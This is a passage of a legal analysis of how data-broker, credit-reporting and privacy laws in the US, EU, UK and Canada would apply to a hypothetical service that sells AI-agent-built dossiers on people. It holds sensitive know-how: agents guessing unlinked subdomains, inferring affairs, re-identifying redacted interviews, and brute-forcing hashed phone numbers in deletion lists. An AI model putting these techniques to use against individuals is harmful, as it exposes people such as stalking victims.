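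A company that sells AI dossiers would compare itself to Vizaline, which also uses software to turn existing documents into a product it sells. A state could answer that a dossier, unlike a map of a field, can tell a stalker where someone lives. The state would have a stronger case for a rule against lying to get records, or against giving out the address of someone with a protective order, than for requiring 6,000 hours of experience before anyone may read public web pages and write about them for money. Colorado's finding that its licence did not prevent clear harm would help the company.

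## What does data-broker law stop?

Unlike licensing law, which regulates the people who investigate, data-broker law regulates companies that sell personal data, so it might reach a dossier service that employs no detectives. The strongest American example is California's Delete Act of 2023, which lets residents send more than 650 companies a single request to delete their data. Its main weakness is that it does not cover information that is already public.

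### Registering as a broker

California's *Civil Code section 1798.99.80* defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. It uses the definition of "business" in the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which covers a company that has revenue above roughly $26 million a year, trades in the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earns half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A tiny company that sells only dossiers could meet the last test.

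The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) runs the registry. Its regulations in *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* define a direct relationship as one in which the person meant to use, buy or ask about the company's products. Someone who contacts a broker only to demand deletion does not form a direct relationship with it. A company is still a broker for any data it sells about its own customers but gathered elsewhere.

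Brokers register every January and pay $6,000. In June 2026 the registry had 581 companies, the most since it opened in 2020, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026). By October it had more than 650.

Each broker must declare what kinds of data it collects, such as precise location, immigration status or union membership. A 2025 amendment, SB 361, also requires brokers to say whether in the past year they sold or shared data with the federal government, a state government, the police, a "foreign actor" (China, Iran, North Korea or Russia) or a developer of generative AI.

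The question about AI developers is the closest the Delete Act comes to AI, and it only requires disclosure. Brokers may keep selling to AI companies and only have to declare that they did. It's also unclear who counts as an AI developer. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) gives the example of a startup that is designing a chatbot and buys location and contact data for a retail tool. The advisory tells the broker to consider whether the startup is a developer of generative AI, but does not answer the question. A company that builds a dossier agent on somebody else's model would be harder to classify.

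A broker that gets its declaration wrong owes $200 for each day the mistake stays in the registry, even if the mistake was innocent. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 361, the agency may not publish the parts of the declaration that state whether a broker collects names, birth dates, phone numbers or email addresses. A woman hiding from a former partner could therefore learn from the registry that a company collects data on union membership, but not that it collects phone numbers.

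### One request to every broker

The deletion system is called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP. Californians have been able to use it since 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start acting on requests on 1 August.

A resident first proves that they live in California, then enters details that brokers might hold, such as a name, birth date, postal code, email address and phone number. They can add a phone's advertising ID or a car's identification number. DROP turns each detail into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, and keeps only the code.

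At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads lists of these codes. It must put its own records into a standard form, in lower case and without punctuation, because one stray capital letter would produce a different code. It then scrambles the records the same way the codes were made and looks for matches. When it finds one, it must delete everything it holds on that person, apart from exempt data, and tell its contractors to do the same. The duty also covers inferences, such as a guess that someone is pregnant. If several people share a matched phone number, the broker can't tell who made the request, so it stops selling all their data instead of deleting it.

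A broker that finds no match must still keep the list and check new records against it before selling them, so people need to ask only once. Someone who opts out of a single people-search site, by contrast, may reappear when the site buys more data.

The codes don't reliably hide phone numbers. Brokers receive the scrambling method along with the list, and there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a dishonest broker could scramble them all and find out which ones belong to people who asked for deletion. The regulations forbid using the lists for anything except deletion, but a breach would be hard to spot.

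By the beginning of October, more than 550,000 people, about 1.4 percent of Californians, had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). At least one broker had deleted data for 99 percent of those who signed up, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70 percent. These are good results for two months, especially since Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found little use of the older right to ask each broker separately. But the figures count brokers without measuring how sensitive the deleted data was, so a person whose data was deleted by 100 marketing firms may still have their home address sold by a people-search site.

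### What it costs to ignore a request

Under California's Delete Act, a broker that fails to delete personal data on request owes $200 per request per day, according to Benesch's *The Era of Centralized Deletion Is Here* (2025). Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in ABC7's *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026), compares the fine to "a parking meter that keeps running". The law sets no maximum, and ignoring 1,000 requests for a month would cost a broker $6 million.

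The penalties so far have been much smaller because they are for late registration, where the $200 daily fine is not multiplied by the number of people affected. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a Virginia broker's fine of $36,400, or 182 days' worth. The broker, SalesIntel, offers more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile numbers, according to CalPrivacy's *Stipulated Final Order* (2026). The company also promised to honour DROP requests, which will probably cost it more than the fine.

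In another case the agency used the CCPA as well as the registration rules. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes a settlement with an Iowa broker that allegedly required people to provide unnecessary information to opt out. Both brokers were based outside California, so a company can't avoid the law by moving to another state. A broker abroad with no assets in the United States would be harder to fine.

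### What brokers may keep

The Act does not apply to companies to the extent that certain other laws cover them. Manatt's *California's Delete Act Has Passed* lists the federal laws on credit reporting, banking and health records, and two state laws on medical and insurance information. These exemptions matter for commercial investigators because the addresses and Social Security numbers in professional databases often come from the identifying part of credit files, which the banking law covers. A Californian who uses DROP may therefore disappear from marketing lists but still be easy for a licensed skip tracer to find.

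The other large gap is the public-information exemption. The Delete Act borrows the CCPA's definition of personal information, which leaves out anything "publicly available". According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026), that term covers:

- information lawfully available from government records
- information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made public
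- information that came from somebody the person told, if the person had not restricted it to a specific audience

Property deeds and court files come under the first heading, and most open social media posts under the second. The third can cover facts that a person never published. If a woman tells her sister about a new job and the sister posts the news, a broker could argue that the woman hadn't limited who could hear it.

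Brokers apply these definitions to their own records. When a broker decides that everything it holds on someone is exempt, it reports "record exempted" to DROP and deletes nothing. The committee worried that brokers could use the exemption as an excuse not to delete data, and that it might in theory cover even hacked data. The worry about hacked data seems exaggerated when a broker knows the source, because the definition requires lawful publication, but a broker that buys data through three intermediaries may not know it.

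The California Legislature amended the Delete Act in September 2026 with *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026), without narrowing this exemption. The bill was partly a response to the Minnesota shootings. An early version would have had state offices send CalPrivacy lists of elected officials and judges, and data brokers would have had to delete those people's data within ten days. ACLU California Action said there was "no principled basis for elevating the concerns of a privileged few". CalPrivacy pointed out that its staff would have to handle officials' details in readable form, which DROP normally avoids.

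The legislature dropped the lists and shortened the cycle for everyone from 45 days to 30. The governor signed the bill on 27 September, and GovBuddy's *AB 883* (2026) notes that most California laws take effect on the following 1 January. From July 2027, state and local offices must tell officials and judges that DROP exists, and government lawyers may sue brokers for damages on behalf of those officials and judges. The bill gives the lawyers no new power to sue on behalf of other people, such as a nurse or teacher with a stalker.

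The bill does little to protect home addresses, even those of officials. A broker that got a legislator's address from a property record or a campaign website could still treat it as public information, keep it and sell it.

A second law signed that day, SB 923, expands the right to delete under the CCPA. Until now, people could make an individual company delete only the data it had collected from them. From January 2027, the right will also cover data the company got from others, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). This helps with companies that buy data but don't sell it, which the Delete Act does not cover. The exemption for public information still applies.

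### Does the service in the test case sell data as a broker?

The service's owners might say that a broker is a company with a warehouse of data, and that they have none.

That argument is weak in California. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026) notes that the Delete Act takes its definitions of "collect" and "sale" from the CCPA. Under the CCPA, collecting includes gathering or accessing information by any means, and selling includes making it available to someone else for money. Neither definition requires the company to keep a copy. A company whose agent reads 200 pages about a man and sends a paying customer a report has collected information and sold it.

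The exemption for publicly available information gives the owners a much better argument. If it covers everything in the dossier, the dossier contains no personal information, and a company that sells no personal information is not a data broker. The service would not have to register, pay the fee or review deletion requests.

Whether everything in a dossier is public depends on how the agent found it. Three kinds of finding from the study by Paleka and colleagues look doubtful:

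- The agent guessed subdomains to find pages that nobody had linked to. The owner of a forgotten family photo page may not have made it available to the general public.
- It searched data from past breaches, which nobody made public lawfully. The service in the test case does not do this, though a public web page can contain stolen data.
- It inferred facts that no page contained, such as an affair that it worked out from the dates of two relationships.

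The inferences matter most, because they are often what the client is paying for. In 2022 California's attorney general advised that an inference a business draws about someone to build a profile is personal information, even if it rests on public facts. On that view, a service that sells inferences about affairs sells personal information and could be a broker. But the opinion is only advisory and concerned people's right to see what companies hold about them. The DROP regulations give that view less support, because they require brokers to delete inferences based at least partly on "personal information", which might exclude those drawn entirely from public pages. A court could rule either way.

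If the service lost that argument, it would have to register. Because it keeps no records to search, it would also have to save the deletion lists and check each new dossier against them before sending it. DROP would then work as a list of people whose non-public information the service may not sell.

The check would often fail because the lists contain scrambled email addresses, phone numbers, and combinations of name, birth date and postal code. If the agent had found a man's employer and his children's names but not his email address, phone number or birth date, it would have nothing to compare. Even if the agent found a match, the service could remove its inference that he was having an affair and still sell his home address from the property register.

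The Delete Act probably does more to reduce what the agent can find. When a broker deletes a phone number it bought from an app, an agent reading the broker's site can no longer find it there.

### Registries in other states, and Maryland

Vermont created the country's first data-broker registry under a 2018 law, and Texas and Oregon also have registries. These are mainly tools for disclosure, and none came with anything like DROP. Feldman told ABC7 in July 2026 that no other state's approach to deletion had California's "knockout power".

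Vermont's law nevertheless suits the test case better in one respect, because it exempts public information only if it relates to someone's business or profession. A home address therefore counts even if it appears in a land record, and a company that sells dossiers with home addresses would probably have to register. Vermont also asks brokers whether they credential their buyers, and forbids anyone to acquire brokered data in order to stalk or harass someone. But the duty it places on the company is weaker, since registration costs little and does not require the company to remove anybody.

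Maryland's privacy law, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026, bans the sale of sensitive data even if the person consents. Sensitive data includes precise location, health, religion, sexual orientation and immigration status. Most other states let a company sell such data with permission, which people often give by tapping a button without reading the text.

The first serious test concerns government buyers. In August 2026, privacy advocates asked Maryland to investigate data brokers, alleging that they were breaking the law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*). The brokers will probably rely on a clause that lets companies cooperate with law enforcement over conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal. That clause fits a company that answers a detective's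 question about one suspect, but it fits less well when an agency subscribes to a database of everyone. People who think their data was sold cannot sue under the law and must leave the case to the attorney general.

Dossiers often contain information that Maryland classifies as sensitive. The agent that Paleka and colleagues tested discovered that a volunteer had a relative in a psychiatric institution. If that fact came from a public post, Maryland's exemption for public information would probably allow its sale. If the agent inferred it, the service would face the same uncertainty as in California, but the rule in question would be a complete ban on selling rather than a duty to delete on request.

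### Federal law

The United States has no general federal law on data brokers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 comes closest, and it treats public information differently from the state laws.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates consumer reports. A consumer report is information about a person's credit, character, reputation, way of life or similar matters that is used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether they get credit, insurance, a job or something similar. A company that regularly assembles such reports for others may supply them only for a permissible purpose. Permissible purposes include lending, insurance, hiring and transactions the person started, such as applying to rent a flat, but not curiosity or searching for a former partner.

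That definition does not exempt public facts. A criminal conviction from a court website is part of a consumer report if an employer buys it to judge an applicant. The Act also covers companies that keep no store of data, as long as they regularly assemble or evaluate information for this purpose. If the service in the test case sold dossiers to recruiters, it would therefore be a consumer reporting agency and have all the duties of one.

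Those duties would have helped the job applicant whose dossier falsely said she had inflated an award. The recruiter would have needed her written permission to order the dossier and would have had to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could have disputed the false statement. The service would also have had to follow reasonable procedures to make the dossier as accurate as possible, and an agent with a 3 percent error rate and no human check might not meet that standard.

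A service can avoid these duties by forbidding customers to use dossiers for hiring or lending, as people-search sites do. The ban must hold in practice, as the penalty on TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate showed. An employer can also avoid the Act by having its own staff run an AI agent, because nobody then supplies a report to a third party. Licensing law has much the same gap for human resources departments.

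The Act also does little for people whose stalkers buy their address, because stalkers don't use it for a decision such as whether to lend them money. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Act, proposed to change that. Credit bureaus collect names, addresses and Social Security numbers to make credit reports, and they also sell this identifying information separately. The proposal would have treated the information as a consumer report, so brokers could have sold it only for a purpose the Act permits. It would also have treated companies that sell data on people's income or debts as credit-reporting agencies, however buyers used the data.

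This rule would have cut off one of the main sources of the addresses that investigators buy, even for good purposes such as finding a witness or an heir, because those purposes are not on the Act's list. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025 under new leadership, so an investigator can still buy the same address for a purpose that the banking law allows.

The Federal Trade Commission has acted against location-data companies one at a time, using its general power to stop unfair business practices. In 2024 it announced orders against X-Mode Social, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. The X-Mode order was the first to ban a broker from selling data on visits to sensitive places such as medical clinics, places of worship and domestic-abuse shelters. Journalists' movements leaked through advertising auctions, and the Mobilewalla order barred the company from keeping data from those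 auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them.

These orders bind only the companies they name. A competitor that does the same thing has been warned, but the commission must bring and prove a new case against it. The orders have no bearing on the test case because the agent buys no location data.

Two other federal rules concern foreign buyers. A 2024 act prohibits data brokers from passing Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars or restricts bulk sales to a slightly longer list of countries. It applies above set thresholds, such as the precise locations of 1,000 devices, and does not cover data that is lawfully public through government records or widely distributed media.

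Both rules protect national security more than individuals. S2T's customers were probably in the Gulf, where Iran is the only country on either list. Another Gulf state's intelligence agency could buy a dossier on an exile in Virginia without breaking these rules. A customer in Moscow could use a front company, and a website that sells to anyone with a credit card would be unlikely to detect it.

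### Daniel's Law

New Jersey has a law that does cover public addresses. In 2020 a lawyer with a grudge against a federal judge, Esther Salas, found her address and shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, at her home. The state passed Daniel's Law later that year. It lets current and former judges, prosecutors and police officers, and their close relatives, demand that anyone stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. The recipient must comply within ten business days, even if the address appears in a public record.

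A 2023 amendment made New Jersey's Daniel's Law a serious threat to brokers. It set minimum damages of $1,000 per violation and let people assign their claims to a company. Atlas Data Privacy then collected the claims of about 19,000 people and, from early 2024, sued more than 100 companies. A broker that ignored requests from all 19,000 would owe at least $19 million.

The companies argued that the law violates the First Amendment because it punishes them for publishing true information. In November 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss the cases on that ground, and the companies appealed. In June 2026, the California Senate's privacy committee called the challenges "largely unsuccessful" but noted that some were pending. Brokers also rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post, but it applies poorly to a company that compiles the reports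 itself.

The hardest case came from Charles Kratovil, a newspaper editor who discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived in Cape May, about two hours' drive away, and got the exact address through a public-records request. After receiving a notice under Daniel's Law, he sued for the right to publish the address. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against him in June 2025, holding that he could report that the director lived in Cape May but that the street and house number added little to the story.

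The ruling is a sensible compromise on those facts. It would work less well for a reporter who wanted to show that a contractor owned an official's house, because the address would be the evidence.

Daniel's Law would easily cover the test case. It applies to anyone who makes a protected address available, whether or not they store it, so the service would have to keep a list of people who had sent notices and remove their addresses from future dossiers. But the law protects only a short list of professions. It does not cover a state legislator such as Melissa Hortman, or a woman whose former husband is looking for her. The service could also leave out the address but name the street's only school and describe the house, and a customer would need little more to find it.

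The table compares how far each law would reach the service.

| Law | Does storing nothing help the service? | Does reading only public pages help? | What the law could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Delete Act | No | Yes, except perhaps for inferences | Register, and check deletion requests before each sale |
| Vermont's registry | Probably not | Not for home addresses | Register |
| Maryland's privacy law | No | Yes, except perhaps for inferences | Stop selling sensitive data |
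| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No | No | Follow credit-reporting rules, if it sells for hiring or lending |
| Foreign-adversary rules | No | Mostly | Refuse certain foreign buyers |
| Daniel's Law | No | No | Leave out the addresses of people who have sent a notice |

### Should public information be exempt?

The exemption has a strong constitutional basis. In 1989 the US Supreme Court overturned a damages award against a Florida newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report, because the name was accurate and the paper had obtained it lawfully. Sorrell v. IMS Health later extended much of that protection to companies that sell data. Courts would probably strike down a law that required every company to delete any court record on request.

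Compiling public records is also useful. Tenants can look up a landlord's eviction record, and a buyer can check who owns a house. If people could remove themselves from every compilation, those with something to hide would be the first to do so.

Brokers also argue that deletion would achieve little while the county still publishes the deed. AI has made this argument stronger. When a person had to search 50 county websites by hand, removing the broker's copy made the address much harder to find. An AI agent can search those websites for a few dollars, so removing the broker's copy now does less to hide the address.

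The case against the exemption also starts from the fact that public records did less harm when they were hard to find and combine. In the Medico case, the Supreme Court gave weight to the privacy interest in a compiled file, but California's exemption applies to each fact separately. The law therefore protects people least from companies that only combine public facts.

People also have little choice about much of this information, so advising them to share less would not help. Buying a house, voting or getting divorced creates a government record, and a relative's post about someone can count as public too.

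Daniel's Law shows one way to narrow the exemption, by protecting the most dangerous fact on request. Extending that right to anyone with a credible fear of violence would cover the people the present law leaves out. It would also make journalists' work harder, since an official accused of corruption might claim to be afraid. Courts would need the power to overrule such claims.

As passed in 2018, the exemption for publicly available information in California's CCPA did not cover a government record that a company used for a purpose incompatible with the one for which the government kept it. The legislature removed that condition in 2019, before the law took effect, and voters widened the exemption in 2020 to include social media posts and other published material. Under the original wording, a title insurer could have used deeds to check who owned a house, while a service that used them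 to tell strangers where someone lives would have had trouble claiming the exemption. But brokers would have had to guess the purpose of each record, and regulators would have had to judge thousands of uses. Courts might also have rejected a rule that allowed or forbade the same true statement depending on the speaker's purpose.

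## When does privacy law forbid identifying someone from public information?

European privacy law has no general exemption for public information. A company that compiles a dossier on someone from open web pages needs a legal reason, and normally has to tell that person. US law mostly allows such dossiers until somebody misuses what the company sold. European regulators have struggled to enforce their rules against companies with no office in Europe.

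### When anonymous data becomes personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, and Britain kept a nearly identical version when it left. Both cover personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A dossier on a named person qualifies. Posts from an anonymous account, or interviews with the names removed, qualify only if someone could work out who wrote or said them.

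Under recital 26, an introductory passage, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law*, 2025). Cost, time and available technology all count. In a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

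Whether data is personal therefore depends partly on how much it costs to identify people. At Hodson's rate, spending four hours on each of Anthropic's 1,250 redacted interviews would cost $625,000, which a court could reasonably have called disproportionate. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested could try all 1,250 for $5,000, at $4 an attempt.

The low cost of an attack matters only if the attack sometimes works. Wen and Li's success rate on those interviews was 3.4 percent, and it's unclear whether a court would call that risk insignificant. A company that releases such transcripts can't easily tell in advance which people are exposed without running the attack. Since the attack costs only $5,000, a regulator could fairly expect the company to run it.

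Data can also become personal after it is stored. A company that stored forum posts as "anonymous" in 2020 may now hold personal data, with all the legal duties that follow, because AI agents have become better at identifying who wrote them. If the company published the posts, it cannot recall copies that others have made.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Defences include journalism in the public interest. The offence applies readily to the interview transcripts but is hard to apply to an anonymous forum account, because the user chose the pseudonym and no organisation removed a name.

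If the law forbids re-identification, a company can argue that nobody is reasonably likely to attempt it, so its data is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply. But the CJEU asks whether the risk of identification is insignificant "in reality", according to PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers*. A ban reduces the real risk less if anyone can break it in private for $4 than if only specialists can.

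### EDPS v SRB

The CJEU returned to the question in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution* reports that SRB staff had already sorted and generalised the comments, and that Deloitte had no access to the registration data linking codes to people. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

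According to the CJEU's press release on *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), an opinion is so closely linked to the person who holds it that it automatically relates to that person. Coded data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The Single Resolution Board still had to tell commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The duty to inform depends on what the collector knows, and the Board knew who the commenters were when it collected the comments.

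Companies that share coded data welcomed the part about recipients, but it has a condition that AI makes harder to meet. The coding must also stop the recipient from identifying people by other means, including "cross-checking with other factors", as quoted in Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation*. If one comment came from a retired dentist in Vigo who bought shares with the money from selling a practice, an agent with web access might find the dentist from those details alone.

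A consulting firm could still meet the condition by keeping the comments on a system with no web access and promising not to identify anyone. Skadden's *In a Landmark Decision, EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not* (2025) lists contractual barriers among the things that can prevent identification. A commercial investigator could hardly make this argument, because European regulators advised in 2007 that one can assume the means of identification exist when the whole purpose is to identify people. Someone who gives an anonymous account to an agent to learn the account owner's name is therefore very probably handling personal data from the start.

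In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for a company that could not identify the person, even if a later recipient could. A company with no AI tools could then sell coded records to an investigator with an AI agent and argue that they were not personal data when it held them.

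*EU Digital Omnibus*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that the wording only restates existing case law. But the EU's data-protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

The member states sided with the authorities. On 21 October 2026 they agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The existing test therefore still applies.

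### Finding a legal basis

The GDPR allows personal data to be processed only on one of six grounds. Processing includes reading, combining and passing on data as well as storing it, so the service in the test case needs one of these grounds even if it keeps no copy.

Investigators who work without a person's knowledge can't ask for that person's consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". The investigator or the client must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the person being investigated must not outweigh it. In 2017 the CJEU considered the case of a Latvian trolleybus company that wanted to sue a taxi passenger who had hit one of its vehicles with the taxi door. The police gave the company his name but withheld his address and identity number. The Court accepted that suing someone for damage is a legitimate interest, and that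 EU law allowed the police to disclose the details but did not require them to.

A process server's search would easily pass this test. The service in the test case cannot even weigh its customers' interests, because it never asks what they are. It would have to ask each customer for a reason, refuse those with bad reasons and keep some record of its decisions, since the GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply.

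Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, politics, sex life and sexual orientation. In 2022 the CJEU ruled that these rules also cover facts that reveal such information indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required people to publish their partners' names, from which readers could infer sexual orientation. The affair that Paleka and colleagues' agent inferred from overlapping dates would almost certainly count as information about sex life. In California, it's uncertain whether the law covers such an inference.

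Without explicit consent, a seller of such information needs one of a few exceptions. One covers facts that the person has "manifestly made public", which would not include a secret affair. Another covers legal claims, which could help an investigator working for a divorce lawyer but not one working for a recruiter. Separate rules restrict private companies from handling criminal convictions unless national law authorises it. A general dossier service would have trouble complying with all of these rules because it doesn't know in advance what its agent will find.

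The Digital Omnibus could make the ordinary legitimate-interest test easier to pass. According to the privacy campaign group noyb (2026), the member states' text would presume a legitimate interest whenever a company processes personal data "in the context of AI". White describes the change more mildly, as clarifying the lawful ground for AI training data while keeping safeguards. If noyb's broad reading is right, a dossier company could claim the presumption just by using AI to investigate people.

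### Telling the person

European law requires a company that collects data about someone from sources other than that person to tell them within a month, or when it first passes the data to anyone else, if that is sooner. A dossier seller would therefore have to notify the subject by the time the client received the file. The notice must say where the data came from and who the recipients, or kinds of recipient, are. This duty to notify would change the trade more than any other European rule, because a woman hiding from a former partner, for example, would learn that someone was looking for her.

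A company need not give notice if that would take disproportionate effort or seriously damage the purpose of the investigation. In 2019, Poland's regulator fined a firm about €220,000 for failing to notify most of the more than six million people whose details it had copied from public business registers. The firm had emailed about 90,000 of them and argued that the first exception covered the rest, because posting letters to them would cost too much. More than 12,000 of the people it emailed objected to the processing, which suggests that many of the others might object if they knew. A dossier service would struggle to argue that notice costs too much, since it handles one person at a time and has often just found that person's address.

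Detectives can make more use of the exception for cases where informing the target would damage the investigation. In 2013, the CJEU ruled on a case about detectives hired by a Belgian estate agents' body to catch people breaking its rules. It held that member states may exempt private detectives from the duty to inform but don't have to. An investigator tracing hidden assets can reasonably argue that a warning would let the target move them. The argument is weaker when a recruiter wants background on a job applicant, and weaker still once the investigation is over.

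People can also ask a company what data it holds about them. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that the company must normally name the actual recipients of that data, so the subject of a dossier could learn who ordered it. A service that stored nothing would have nothing to disclose. It might defend this as data minimisation, which the GDPR encourages, but it would also have no evidence that it had checked its customers.

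### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in "purely personal or household" activity. The CJEU has read this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who put details about colleagues, including one's foot injury, on a public web page. In 2014 it reached the same conclusion about a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath.

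A person who looks up an old school friend with an AI agent is probably exempt, but someone who unmasks an anonymous critic and posts the name is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a jealous man who runs an agent on his own computer to find his former wife and tells nobody. The Czech case suggests that activity directed at people outside the home can lose the exemption, but regulators rarely pursue individuals, and criminal harassment law would be a more natural response.

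The exemption never covers a business that provides the means. The company in the test case would therefore owe its full duties even if its customer owed none. So would a detective who runs the agent for a client, or a human resources department that runs it on staff. California's licensing law exempts in-house employees, but the GDPR has no equivalent exemption.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is the clearest test of these rules because it built its database by copying faces from public websites without telling anyone. The New York company now advertises more than 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*.

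| Country | Penalty | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for not complying | 2022–2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |

The EU fines against Clearview total nearly €96 million, and no regulator seems to have collected any of it. Clearview has no office in Europe and no known assets there to seize. The Dutch regulator said it would look at whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, which could at least make travelling to Europe risky for the managers.

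Regulators can more easily enforce privacy law against a foreign seller's local customers than against the seller. In 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview without authorisation. An investigator in Stockholm who bought dossiers from an overseas service would be just as exposed to enforcement.

Clearview has fought hardest in Britain. The regulator, the ICO, also issued an enforcement notice in May 2022, according to its *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). In 2023 a tribunal held that the ICO had no power to issue the notice or the fine, because Clearview's clients were foreign police and government agencies.

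The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. According to its summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the case depended on the rule that the GDPR covers foreign companies whose processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour. The judges held that monitoring does not require a person to watch. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later profiling can be enough, even if someone else does the profiling. They also held that a private company is still subject to the law when it works for foreign police.

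Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's arguments that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. A photograph doesn't show where its subject lives, so the company may be unable to delete UK residents' faces without deleting many others. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Clearview also relies on its clients being foreign states. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, replies that only states can claim state immunity. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the company broke the law, and the dispute over the 2022 fine would continue into 2027.

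The Upper Tribunal's reasoning would probably cover a foreign company that sells dossiers on people in Britain. A dossier that reconstructs someone's jobs, relationships and travels over ten years resembles monitoring more than a stored photograph does, although the company's lawyers would point out that its service looks at a person only once, while Clearview keeps a permanent database. If the client then watches the person, the company's work would also relate to the client's monitoring.

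British Columbia's privacy law has a narrower exemption for "publicly available" information than California's. It covers only listed kinds of source, and the province's regulator held that social media pages were not among them. The province's appeal court upheld the regulator's finding against Clearview in February 2026. In 2025, an Alberta judge held that the similar list in that province's law was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression, but still found Clearview's use of the images unreasonable.

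### The AI Act's ban on face scraping

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has directly banned part of what Clearview did. It prohibits selling, putting into service for this purpose, or using AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or security cameras. Unlike the GDPR's legitimate-interests test, the ban applies without weighing the company's interests against those of the people in the images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

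The ban does not cover dossiers. Paleka and colleagues' agent collected about 12 photographs per person, but its search targeted a named individual and it didn't build a facial recognition database. A company could scrape all public posts in Europe and profile their writers from the text without breaching the ban, although it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

### Why US law protects public facts weakly

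The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, so a person who objects to a dossier usually starts with the privacy torts, the wrongs for which one private person can sue another. Most states recognise some or all of these four: intruding into someone's private affairs, publicising private facts, publicising something that puts a person in a false light, and exploiting a person's name or image.

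None of the four privacy torts fits the test case well. Reading a public web page is not an intrusion. The two publicity torts generally require the defendant to tell the public at large, but a dossier goes to one client. The appropriation claim failed against Docusearch in the Boyer case and would probably fail here for the same reason.

Ralph Nader's lawsuit against General Motors shows what courts treat as intrusion. After Nader criticised the safety of its cars, the company allegedly had investigators question his acquaintances, tap his phone and follow him. In 1970 New York's highest court, applying the law of Washington, D.C., held that merely gathering information about someone is not an invasion of privacy. But tapping a phone could be, and so could following a man into a bank closely enough to see the denominations of his banknotes. By this standard, an AI agent that guesses the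 address of an unlisted family photo page might invade privacy, but one that only reads search results would not.

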